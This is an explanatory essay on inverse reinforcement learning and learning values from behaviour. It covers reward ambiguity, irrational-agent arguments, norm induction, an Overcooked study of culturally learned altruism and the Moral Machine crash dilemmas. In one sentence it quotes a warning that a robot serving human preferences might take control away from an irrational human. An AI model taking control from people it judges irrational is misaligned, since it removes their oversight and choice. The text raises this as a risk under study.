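The observed average is $\tilde f$, the model's expected average is $E_w[f]$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If people visited the shared counter more often than the current weights predict, the weight on visiting it goes up. The fitting stops when the two averages agree. For long tasks, the program computes the expected counts in two passes. It first works backwards from the end to find how likely each action is in each state, then forwards from the start to find how often each state is expected to occur.

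A single choice is enough to show the rule at work. A hundred people each get a request for help and can either keep an onion or share it. Keeping has reward 0 and sharing has reward $w$, so the formula gives

$$P(\text{share}) = \frac{e^w}{1+e^w}$$

In the recordings, 20 people share. The program begins at $w = 0$, which predicts that half of them will. The gap is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the new weight is −0.3. This predicts that 43% will share, which is still too many, so the next step lowers the weight to about −0.53, and so on in ever smaller steps. The fitting ends when the prediction is exactly 20%, at

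$$w = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$$

The machine's behaviour then depends on how its designer uses this number. An imitation learner trained on the same recordings would share 20% of the time, as the people did. A machine that treats $w$ as its reward and maximises it would never share, because −1.39 is less than 0. IRL can therefore eliminate a behaviour that people show less than half the time, so an error in the sign of a reward can do more damage than an equally large error in a copied frequency.

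### The same counts with the opposite value

Suppose now that 70 of the 100 people never noticed the request. They kept their onions, but they had not refused anybody. Of the 30 who did notice, 20 shared and 10 didn't. Only these 30 made a choice, so

$$w = \ln\frac{20}{10} = \ln 2 \approx +0.69$$

The people who knew about the request tended to prefer sharing, and a machine that maximises this reward would always share. Both explanations predict that 20 people in 100 share, so more data of the same kind could not distinguish between them.

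More generally, if a fraction $n$ of people noticed and everyone else kept the onion, the weight is $\ln\left(0.2/(n-0.2)\right)$. The weight is −1.39 if everybody noticed, 0 if 40% did, and grows without limit as $n$ falls towards 20%. Inferring the value therefore requires knowing what people believed about their situation, which a log usually doesn't record.

Economists had run into the same difficulty with dynamic discrete choice, a family of methods that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust show that its standard version is almost the same mathematically as a later form of maximum-entropy IRL. But the economists assume that each person chooses the best option, and that the choice looks random only because the researcher can't see everything the person sees. On this reading, the 20% who shared had reasons that weren't recorded in the log. One might also read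 the exponential formula as describing people who make mistakes, in which case some of the 20% may have shared by mistake.

Sometimes one can assume the reward is known and infer people's beliefs from what they do. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and used their serves to infer how likely they thought each direction was to succeed. That assumption is safe in tennis, but a machine learning from how people share onions can't assume the reward, because the reward is what it has to learn.

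### Rewards that behaviour can't separate

Even if people noticed everything and always chose well, their behaviour would still be compatible with more than one reward. Some of the differences are harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the best policy as it was. But one can also move reward from one step to another without changing the policy. Let $h$ be any function that gives each state a number. Then the reward

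$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$. Over a whole course of action, what the function $h$ adds at one step it takes away at the next.

For example, one cook may care only that the colleague's soup gets finished, and another only about putting onions on the counter, with each outcome worth 1. If every onion on the counter ends up in a soup, and discounting is slight, both cooks will behave the same way. But if the colleague goes home early, the first cook stops, while the second keeps putting out onions that nobody will use.

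*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no amount of data from the same environment can remove this ambiguity. A machine can always fit the behaviour perfectly by using the logarithm of how often people chose each action as the reward, but this reward only repeats the frequencies. In the onion example, it is $\ln 0.2$ for sharing and $\ln 0.8$ for keeping, a difference of −1.39 again.

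Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state. For example, a study of readers of serialised fiction set the reward for giving up on the story to zero, and the onion example set the reward for keeping to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly but make wrong predictions when the situation changes.

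Another way is to watch the same person in two environments. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that this identifies the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments. The evening when the colleague goes home early is such a second environment. Some predictions are also the same for every reward that fits, so it is not always necessary to find the right reward. These results assume that the person's choices follow the formula in both environments, with the same reward in each.

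### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The most fundamental objection concerns people who don't choose well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is everything that turns what the person wants into what the person does, including forgetfulness, bias and bad planning. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

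A machine cannot infer values from behaviour without further assumptions, because any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour $\pi$ regardless. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together, and argued that this measure favours the wrong explanations.

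Their argument starts from the observation that any pair that fits already contains the policy, since a short program can apply the planner to the reward. Given the policy, another short program can build one of these three pairs:

- a person who wants nothing and acts out $\pi$ anyway
- a person who gets reward for doing exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward
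- a person who gets negative reward for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward

Each of these is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of all. A believable account of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to specify the person's biases, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that this account is much longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove.

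The part of the argument about reversed values does not depend on that conjecture. If we take any account of what a person wants, reverse the sign of every reward, and add a planner that reverses it back, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. In the onion example, with Jeon and colleagues' $\beta$, which measures how reliably people choose the better option, the probability of sharing depends only on the product $\beta w$. Recordings in which 20% share fix this product at −1.39. People who dislike sharing ($w = -1.39$) and choose fairly sensibly ($\beta = 1$) fit the data exactly as well as people who like sharing ($w = +1.39$) and tend to do the opposite of what they want ($\beta = -1$).

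Armstrong and Mindermann reject the second explanation, as anyone would, but they argue that the reason for rejecting it is not in the behaviour. They call such reasons normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People fairly often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

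The argument seems right, and it applies to survey answers as well as recorded behaviour, because answering a survey is also an action and a policy includes what a person would say if asked. Asking the 70 people whether they noticed the request would settle the question in practice, but only because we assume that most people answer such questions honestly. But very weak assumptions are enough to rule out the absurd explanations. For example, we can rule out the reversed cooks by assuming that people don't systematically try to defeat their own aims. It is harder to choose between two believable explanations, as with the request that many people may have missed.

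### Ways to narrow the possibilities

One response is to build in assumptions about human error. The exponential formula already does this by assuming that people make mistakes, but make serious ones less often. It works badly when people repeat the same mistake, because the program treats the repetition as evidence of a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann describe 2015 work by Evans and others that modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. This can work for biases that somebody has thought to include.

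*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only an upper limit on how much reward each person or group loses by behaving imperfectly, not a theory of how people go wrong. The method keeps every reward that satisfies all the limits. In a simplified version of the onion example, let $w$ be anything between −1 and 1, and suppose the first group, in which 20% share, loses at most 0.1 per choice on average compared with always taking the better option. If $w$ is positive, the group loses $0.8w$, and if it is negative, $0.2|w|$, so $w$ must be between −0.5 and 0.125. A second group with the same values and the same limit shares 70% of the time, which puts $w$ between about −0.14 and 0.33. Both groups stay within the limit only if $w$ is between about −0.14 and 0.125.

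Neither group behaved perfectly, but their different faults narrowed the range from both sides. Kim and colleagues prove that the range never grows as data come in, and that it can converge on the correct rewards even if nobody in the data behaves almost optimally. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy estimates stay wrong by a fixed amount. But a reward of zero makes any behaviour optimal, so zero remains in the onion range, and the method needs extra rules to exclude such trivial answers. Somebody also has to supply the limits. There may be records of a robot operator's skill, but judging how far a community falls short of its own values would already require knowing a lot about those values.

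Watching people in several environments helps test plausible alternative explanations of their behaviour. The researchers could repeat the onion experiment with a request too loud to miss. If about two-thirds of people then shared, it would be much more plausible that most had missed the request the first time. But a loud request in front of others also puts people under pressure, so it might change their reasons as well as their attention.

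Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no number of environments can solve the general problem, and illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that she will lose. Both explanations fit her call, though the aims are opposite. They accept that in practice we could tell the aims apart by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but point out that this assumes she plays sensibly towards some aim. They also suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision, since a calculation based on her cards would suggest that she wants the money, and one based on Bob's manner would suggest that she wants to flatter him. For a human, this would require knowing which brain processes represent what.

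Hadfield-Menell and others proposed cooperative IRL in 2016 as a game in which a human and a robot both get the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human therefore has a reason to teach. A cook might carry an onion slowly to the counter and wait for the robot to look, which would waste time if no robot were there. The robot can learn more from this than from watching the cook work normally. It also has a reason to ask, or to hold back until it knows more.

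It doesn't help with recordings of people who didn't know a machine would learn from them. The robot also still needs an assumption about how the human chooses what to show. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the robot learns to behave well without forming an explicit account of particular values, so nobody can check what it has learned about fairness. And a robot that has learned someone's reward may conclude that the person pursues it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot which best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human".

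### Learning norms instead of rewards

A reward function represents a norm as one more thing people like or dislike. Some researchers instead represent norms separately, as rules that limit how people pursue what they want.

One method infers constraints by taking people's ordinary aims as known and looking for useful actions that they avoid. Suppose a cook can fetch onions from the store or, more quickly, take them from a colleague's tray. If the designer values the tray's advantage at one unit, the exponential formula predicts that the cook will use the tray 73% of the time. The probability that the next ten onions all come from the store is then about two in a million. If they do all come from the store, the program adds the rule "never take from a colleague's tray", which raises the probability of that outcome to one. This works only if the designer is right about the cook's aims. An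 empty tray would also produce the same record, even if the cook followed no such rule.

Sanctions can help to distinguish these cases, because people aren't scolded for failing to use an empty tray. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, mention earlier systems in which simulated agents learned norms from punishment, including one in which agents learned to punish in line with public signals. They explain that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive for following it. The drawback is that these agents adjusted their habits by trial and error, which can take millions of steps. A learner also has to tell sanctions from mere aggression, since both can hurt equally.

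Oldenburg and Tan's own agents learned norms from behaviour alone, without sanctions. They picked apples for reward in a simulated world. The apples grew back more slowly as a nearby river got dirtier, and cleaning the river took effort. Each agent had a visible role, such as cleaner or farmer. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that required cleaners to clean the river when more than 30% of it was dirty. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps and tried to identify the norms from a list of 68 candidates.

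For each candidate norm $\nu$, the learner started with a low probability and revised it by Bayes' rule after every action $a$ that it saw:

$$P(\nu \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)$$

The learner found $P(a \mid \nu)$ by planning as the other agent would if it followed the norm while still collecting apples. An agent that walks past apples on somebody else's land is acting against its own interest, which raises the probability of a rule against taking them. The learner also assumed that everyone shared the same norms and already knew them, which let it combine evidence from all three agents. This assumption is strong, but it may be close to the one the three-year-olds made about dragging bark.

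The learner picked up most of the five norms within the 300 steps, but it gave the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner an average probability of only 40%. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed. This is a serious weakness in a method for learning moral norms, because many of them are hard to live up to.

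The learner also picked up many norms that weren't there. By the end it had adopted 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% were real. With longer observation, the learner found more of the real norms but also believed in more false ones. Some of the errors were only near-duplicates, such as a rule about a river 40% dirty alongside one about 30%. Others came from mistaking a fact about the world for a rule. The cleaners kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anybody move about when it was dirtier than that, and it inferred that doing so was forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan call such mistaken rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

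In a further experiment, old agents died and new ones replaced them. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties tended to disappear, sometimes even when agents lived for 600 steps. A duty applies only to some agents at some times, so newcomers rarely see anyone perform it. In another test, three agents that started with no norms watched each other and gradually converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Tan had built the agents to want to follow whatever they believed to be a norm, so a machine that learns norms in this way will adopt a pointless or harmful custom as readily as a useful one.

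### Learning the values of groups

The methods described so far mostly look for one reward or one set of norms. A group based mainly at King Juan Carlos University in Madrid, which scores options separately for each value, adds a set of weights for each person. Everyone shares the scores $r_i$, and person $j$ gives them the weights $w_{j,i}$:

$$r_j(s,a) = \sum_i w_{j,i}\, r_i(s,a)$$

The group calls these weights a person's value system. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* infers both parts from simulated behaviour and comparisons, in a firefighting task and a route-choice task modelled on Shanghai's roads. The route task was difficult because the values were correlated. If the quickest roads are also the most comfortable, a driver who takes them reveals little about whether speed or comfort matters more to them.

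*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* sorts people into groups with similar weights. The researchers used data on 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each answered nine questions about which of two journeys they would prefer. A single set of weights accounted for 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, and three sets accounted for 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, put nearly all the weight on comfort. About 88 people gave most weight to time, and about 38 to cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, although the program had no information about why people were travelling.

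That last result suggests that the groups are meaningful. The importance of comfort is more doubtful. The researchers defined a journey as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where these two measures disagreed, the researchers let the program decide which journey was more comfortable. They suspect that the version with a single set of weights used this freedom to fit the travellers' choices. If so, "comfort" partly means whatever the travellers chose. The travellers also made these choices in a questionnaire and didn't have to catch any of the trains.

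The group has since argued against relying on behaviour alone. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) call it risky to learn values from records of behaviour, because a program may learn to separate the best conduct from everything else but not to rank the rest. For example, a program that has seen only good firefighters may be unable to determine whether it is worse to ignore the rules or to arrive late. In their method, people therefore compare two courses of action, both overall and by how well each serves a particular value. The comparisons continue while the program learns, so that they cover the actions it tends to choose.

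They tested it on simulated people. In the firefighting task, the method reproduced about 97% of the preferences of 15 agents. An earlier version, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, reproduced 92% but led to incompetent firefighting. In a driving task with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, the new method found only four to six groups, though these still accounted for 91% of the agents' preferences. The researchers had programmed the simulated agents' answers and conduct to follow from the same values. Real people may say one thing and do another, so these tests can't show what the method would learn from them.

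## What happened when an AI learned sharing by watching people play a game?

Oliveira and colleagues recorded 300 American adults playing a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Players had repeated chances to help a stranger by sacrificing some of their own score. The researchers then tested whether agents trained on the recordings would share as the people had, and whether they would still do so when the task changed.

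### Two kitchens and a bridge

In the game, two chefs work for 60 seconds in adjacent kitchens. A soup takes three onions, and a chef earns 10 points for each soup delivered. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left chef can leave onions for the other on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time away from cooking.

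Every participant played three rounds with a computer-controlled bot, without knowing it was one. In Rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the easier kitchen, and the bot called for help with an exclamation mark whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2, they swapped sides. The bot left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the participants and never shared with the other half.

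Of the participants, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had found that Latinos in the US tend to give more weight to the welfare of the group. In Round 1, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p < 0.001), but group membership accounted for only about 4% of the variation in sharing, going by the reported test statistic. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025), a University of Washington article about the project, describes altruistic responses as "far more pronounced" among the Latino participants, which seems too strong.

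Participants who had received help in Round 2 roughly doubled their sharing in Round 3. Those who had received none had also worked in the harder kitchen but shared about as much as before, so experiencing the disadvantage was apparently not enough to make people more generous.

The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in Round 1. Doubling the overall Round 1 average would add about 0.18 onions per soup, more than the 0.10 difference between the two groups. A minute with a generous partner may therefore have changed sharing more than cultural background did. The agents learned from Round 1 alone, and agents trained on Round 3 might have learned a much smaller difference.

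### Other explanations for the gap

The White group was 78% women and the Latino group 52%, and men shared more than women. In an appendix, the researchers controlled for age, gender and political orientation. Men shared about 10% more in Round 1, an effect the researchers call twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. Latino participants still shared significantly more than White participants after these controls.

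The appendix doesn't give the size of the remaining difference, but it can be roughly estimated. The proportion of men was 26 percentage points higher in the Latino group. If men passed 0.1 more onions per soup than women, this imbalance would account for about 0.026 of the 0.10 gap. If they passed 0.2 more, which is double the raw gap, it would account for about half. These controls applied only to the comparison between people. The paper describes no adjustment for gender in the training data, so the agents presumably learned the whole gap, including the part due to the gender imbalance.

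Some participants may also have kept their onions because they didn't understand the bridge. Before playing, they had to show that they could move around, take ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup, but the paper does not list passing an onion among these actions. Someone who didn't know what the bridge was for in Round 1 would have looked selfish in the recordings, and could have learned when the bot used it in Round 2. That might explain part of the increase in Round 3.

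Sharing also didn't cost anyone money, because nobody's pay depended on the number of soups. Most participants received $2 for about ten minutes. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that paying this way may have increased the difference between the groups, and suggest paying people per soup in a future study.

### Turning the recordings into rewards

The researchers cut the Round 1 recordings into 2,958 traces, each covering what a player did with one onion. In 476 of them, the onion ended up on the bridge. They made four datasets from these traces: one with only sharing, one with no sharing, one from Latino players and one from White players. They also removed the moments when a player stood still, which makes the data tidier but removes any sign that a player hesitated over a request for help.

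The counts are hard to reconcile with the averages for Round 1. The other 2,482 onions went into the players' own pots and were enough for at most 827 soups, so the players as a whole passed at least 0.57 onions per soup. That is about three times the average implied by the two groups' figures. Some people may have passed many onions but delivered no soup, and so had no onions-per-soup figure. Or the averages may be shares of all the onions people picked up, since the 476 onions passed were 16% of the 2,958 picked up. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which makes the size of the gap between the groups less certain but gives no reason to doubt which group shared more.

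Of the 18 numbers that describe each moment, six give the player's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. Four show which way the player is facing, and four show whether the player is carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove. The last four are yes-or-no values for whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, and whether each of the two chefs is holding one. None of the numbers shows whether the other chef has called for help, so the learned reward cannot distinguish between answering a request and leaving an onion for someone who hasn't asked.

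The researchers used a "deep" version of maximum-entropy IRL, which replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Their small network had one hidden layer of 200 units and turned the 18 numbers into a single reward. As in the simpler version, training adjusted the reward to bring the agent's behaviour closer to the recordings.

To measure how much each of the four resulting reward functions favoured sharing, the researchers took paths from the human recordings and calculated

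$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step on sharing paths}}{\text{average reward per step on cooking paths}}$$

after rescaling the rewards. If the steps towards the bridge earned 0.3 on average and the steps towards the pot earned 0.6, the ratio would be 0.5. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the one trained on no sharing. Even the last had a ratio above zero, because some features that earn reward, such as holding an onion, are present on both kinds of path.

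The University of Washington's news release reported that the Latino-trained agent "gave away more onions than the other agent". The paper supports this with the ratio and an example run by each agent, rather than a count of onions. The ratio and the number of onions given away might not change together, because a small change in the ratio could change a reward-maximising agent's behaviour completely or not at all.

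Oliveira and colleagues accept that ordinary imitation could also have produced an agent for each group that behaved like the group's average member, so the case for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) depends mainly on the tests in new situations.

### Six new kitchens

For the first test, the researchers moved the player's starting position, the onion store and the counters to make six new kitchens. In three of them, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it, as in the original kitchen. In two it took more steps, and in one about the same number. The agents received no further training.

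The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six kitchens. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the kitchens where sharing took fewer steps. The result is reasonable, but the test was not demanding, because the game and its 18 features were the same and only the distances had changed. The paper reports no human play in the new kitchens, so it is unknown whether people would have adjusted their sharing in the same way.

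### From onions to money

In the second test, the "keep or donate" problem, one agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, each agent has to spend 1 unit, or 2 units with a probability of 20%. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one receives 2. At every step, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit.

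On average, the first agent earns 10 units every 8 steps, or 1.25 per step, and spends 1.2, leaving it almost nothing to spare over the long run. The poorer agent also spends 1.2 per step but earns only 0.25, so it will be out of money most of the time unless it gets donations.

The researchers took two values from the cooking game. The value of "onions in pot" became the value of "I have the resource", which was 1 for every agent. The value of "other agent has onion" became the value of "other agent has the resource", which was 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained agent. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 for having no money.

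A rough calculation shows what these numbers mean for a decision. An agent that runs out of money for one step loses the 1 point it would have had for being solvent and pays the penalty of 1, so this costs it 2 points. If a donation keeps the other agent solvent for one more step, it is worth $w$ points, where $w$ is the value placed on the other's having money. If the donation also raises the agent's own risk of going broke by $p$, it is worthwhile when

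$$w > 2p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{w}{2}$$

| Training data | Value of the other agent's having money ($w$) | Largest extra risk worth taking for one donation |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 0% |
| White participants | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Only sharing | 1 | 50% |

The limits are lower if the agent stays broke for longer. With three steps to wait until payday, it would lose 6 points, and the limits would fall to 4.5% for the Latino-trained agent and 1.3% for the White-trained agent. Without the penalty, which the researchers added themselves, an agent would lose only 1 point for one step without money, and the limits in the table would double.

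Over 100 simulated runs, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. This difference remained when the researchers doubled the length of each run or changed the probability of the larger expense. Both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out, as expected from the calculation.

But the ranking followed almost automatically from the two weights. Let $A$ be the total reward that an agent expects from its own money, including penalties, and $B$ the number of steps for which it expects the other agent to be solvent, both discounted in the same way. The agent maximises $A + wB$. If the best plan for a weight $w$ gives $A$ and $B$, and the best plan for a larger weight $w'$ gives $A'$ and $B'$, then

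$$A + wB \ge A' + wB' \quad\text{and}\quad A' + w'B' \ge A + w'B$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(w'-w)(B'-B) \ge 0$, so $B'$ cannot be smaller than $B$. If both agents plan well, the one with a weight of 0.27 will keep the other player solvent for at least as long as the one with a weight of 0.08. The simulation shows how much their donations differ, but it could hardly have shown the White-trained agent helping more.

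The important step was therefore the move from onions to money, which the researchers made by hand. They acknowledge this and warn that hand-made features can introduce bias. Some of their choices are debatable. An onion in the pot is progress towards points, which isn't quite the same as having money. They didn't use the feature "agent has onion", which seems closer to "I have the resource". The other chef could also be holding an onion it had fetched itself, so the value of the feature "other chef has onion" is not necessarily the value of giving. And since the reward came from a neural network, the effect of one feature could depend on the others, which a single number per feature cannot show.

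Nobody has checked the prediction against people, because no participants played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues propose this test, and write that an agent whose donations did not match those of its group would be "culturally misaligned". As one reason for a possible mismatch, they mention an earlier study in which Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game about trust differently when the researcher framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a change of framing can alter behaviour within one game, a weight learned from watching people share onions may not reliably predict how the same people treat money.

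### Concern for others or something else

There is also a more technical reason to doubt the weights. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. For two chefs, their model gives the first chef the reward

$$R_1 = r_1 + \lambda_1 r_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are what each chef wants for itself and $\lambda_1$ is the first chef's level of altruism. A selfish chef has a level of 0, and a chef who likes to see the other fail has a negative level. Recordings of a single pair generally leave several combinations of aims and altruism possible. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that watching each agent with different partners can determine the level of altruism exactly, provided that the agents behave differently enough from one pairing to another.

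The method was tested on three simulated chefs in an *Overcooked*-style kitchen, all of them selfish or slightly hostile. On a scale where guessing would give an error of 1, the method's error in estimating altruism was 0.008 with recordings of all three possible pairs, and 0.076 with the same number of recordings from only one pair.

The researchers then used the estimates to build AI agents with any level of altruism they chose. A rival method failed to separate the chefs' own aims from their attitudes to each other. When the researchers raised the intended altruism of agents built with that method, the agents' partners did no better and sometimes did worse. An agent meant to be kind can therefore do harm if it is wrong about what the other person wants.

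Their paper is relevant to the design of Oliveira and colleagues' study, though it is not a reply to it. All the participants in Round 1 played with the same kind of bot, so the recordings may not be enough to determine how much they cared about the other chef. Varying the bot's behaviour in the recordings used for training would help. However, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that people know each other's aims and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The increase in sharing after Round 2 suggests that real people are not so consistent.

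### The comparison that is missing

Oliveira and colleagues contrasted their approach with learning from stated judgements but didn't train any agents on them, so the study can't show which kind of data works better. They could have asked the same 300 people when a chef ought to pass an onion, trained a second pair of agents on the answers, and compared all four agents with what people did in the donation game. Joseph's article misses the contrast and describes the data as coming from "individuals making explicit value judgments", which the researchers said they had avoided.

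No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite approach, asking people explicitly which values should take priority, because people can arrive at similar answers from different values. They asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to state their priorities in particular situations. Participants could answer a question only if they had rated it as realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere.

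The same argument applies to passing onions. Yao and colleagues also found that people's priorities could reverse from one topic to another, and that general values questionnaires were a weak guide to priorities in specific situations. Both findings are further reasons for caution about generalising from onions to money. Their estimates of a community's values also shifted when they included only some of its subgroups, which is a concern for a White sample made up mostly of women. However, their evidence comes from what people wrote, and participants did not have to give anything up to act on their stated priorities.

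### Culturally attuned AI as a proposal

The experiment was meant to support a broader proposal that an AI system should learn the values of the community it operates in instead of following one universal code. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), the study's preprint, proposed that an agent "should acquire that community's moral, ethical, and cultural codes". The published version is more cautious. It argues that an AI system "could" learn a community's values by observation, and its title mentions only altruistic values. Meltzoff told Joseph that the study was only an initial "proof of concept".

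Rajesh Rao, the senior author, expects the approach to scale with more data from more cultures. In the university's release, Rao suggested that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. That would be a large step from an agent that works from 18 numbers describing a kitchen. Oliveira and colleagues say it is still unclear how much data an agent would need to adapt to a new group, and whether it would need new features. Their game also offered one clear way to be altruistic, whereas in real life people may disagree about what would help.

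The researchers see an advantage in letting designers inspect the features of a reward function to check what the system has learned about sharing. They also warn that an agent could pick up a group's prejudices, and suggest filtering what it learns from and what it does. Another risk they discuss is that someone could use an agent that imitates a person's culture to win that person's trust, on a scale that no human swindler could manage.

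Ethnic labels are another difficulty. According to San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), the researchers want culturally attuned AI to recognise context and stay flexible, without categorising individuals or reinforcing stereotypes. But they divided their training data by whether people identified as Latino or White, and this division accounted for only about 4% of the variation in sharing. A system that assumed a Latino user was generous, or a White user less so, would often be wrong. The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues groups people by their preferences instead of by ethnicity, but it would need some information about a new user's preferences before assigning them to a group.

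## How do answers to crash dilemmas become a decision rule?

The Moral Machine website collected tens of millions of stated judgements about crashes involving self-driving cars. Some of the people who built it worked with computer scientists to turn the answers into a rule a car could apply.

### The dilemmas and the choices

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car with failed brakes will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 types including a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

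Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session, one of which was completely random. The other 12 included two for each of six factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The website also randomly varied whether saving a group required the car to swerve, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors always knew for certain who would die and what sort of person each character was.

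With nine factors in play, a single answer is hard to interpret. Someone who saves a girl crossing on a green light instead of an old man in the car may care about age, gender or the law. The researchers therefore calculated an average marginal component effect for each factor. This is the average change in a group's chance of survival when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. For age it was

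$$P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young}) - P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old}) = 0.49$$

When a dilemma sets a young group against an old one, the two groups' probabilities of being saved add up to 1, so they must be about 0.745 for the young group and 0.255 for the old. Young characters were no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally or sitting in the car, so the effects of those factors cancel out over millions of answers.

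The figure of 0.49 does not show how many people favour the young. It could arise if everybody saved the young about three-quarters of the time, or if 49% of people always saved the young and the rest ignored age.

The other strong preferences were for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. The preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker but clear. Visitors most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared criminals slightly less often than dogs.

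### Three clusters and a German rule

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit characters more strongly, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in all three clusters gave about the same weight to whether pedestrians were obeying the law.

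Some of the differences between countries correlate with conditions in those countries. People in countries with more unequal incomes showed a stronger preference for saving high-status characters, and people in countries with weaker rule of law were more tolerant of jaywalkers. The researchers did not try to establish the causes of these correlations.

The preference for the young conflicts with the only official guidelines at the time, which Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued in 2017. One rule prohibited distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, but left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Another put human life above animal life, which most visitors would have accepted. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first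 time a car sacrifices a child. They did not argue that the commission should give way to public opinion, and whether a majority's view can justify a policy is a separate question.

### From answers to a policy

Average effects describe opinion, but they don't determine what a car should do when it can save either one child or two adults. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that makes such choices using 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors, whom they treated as voters. The system is meant only for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

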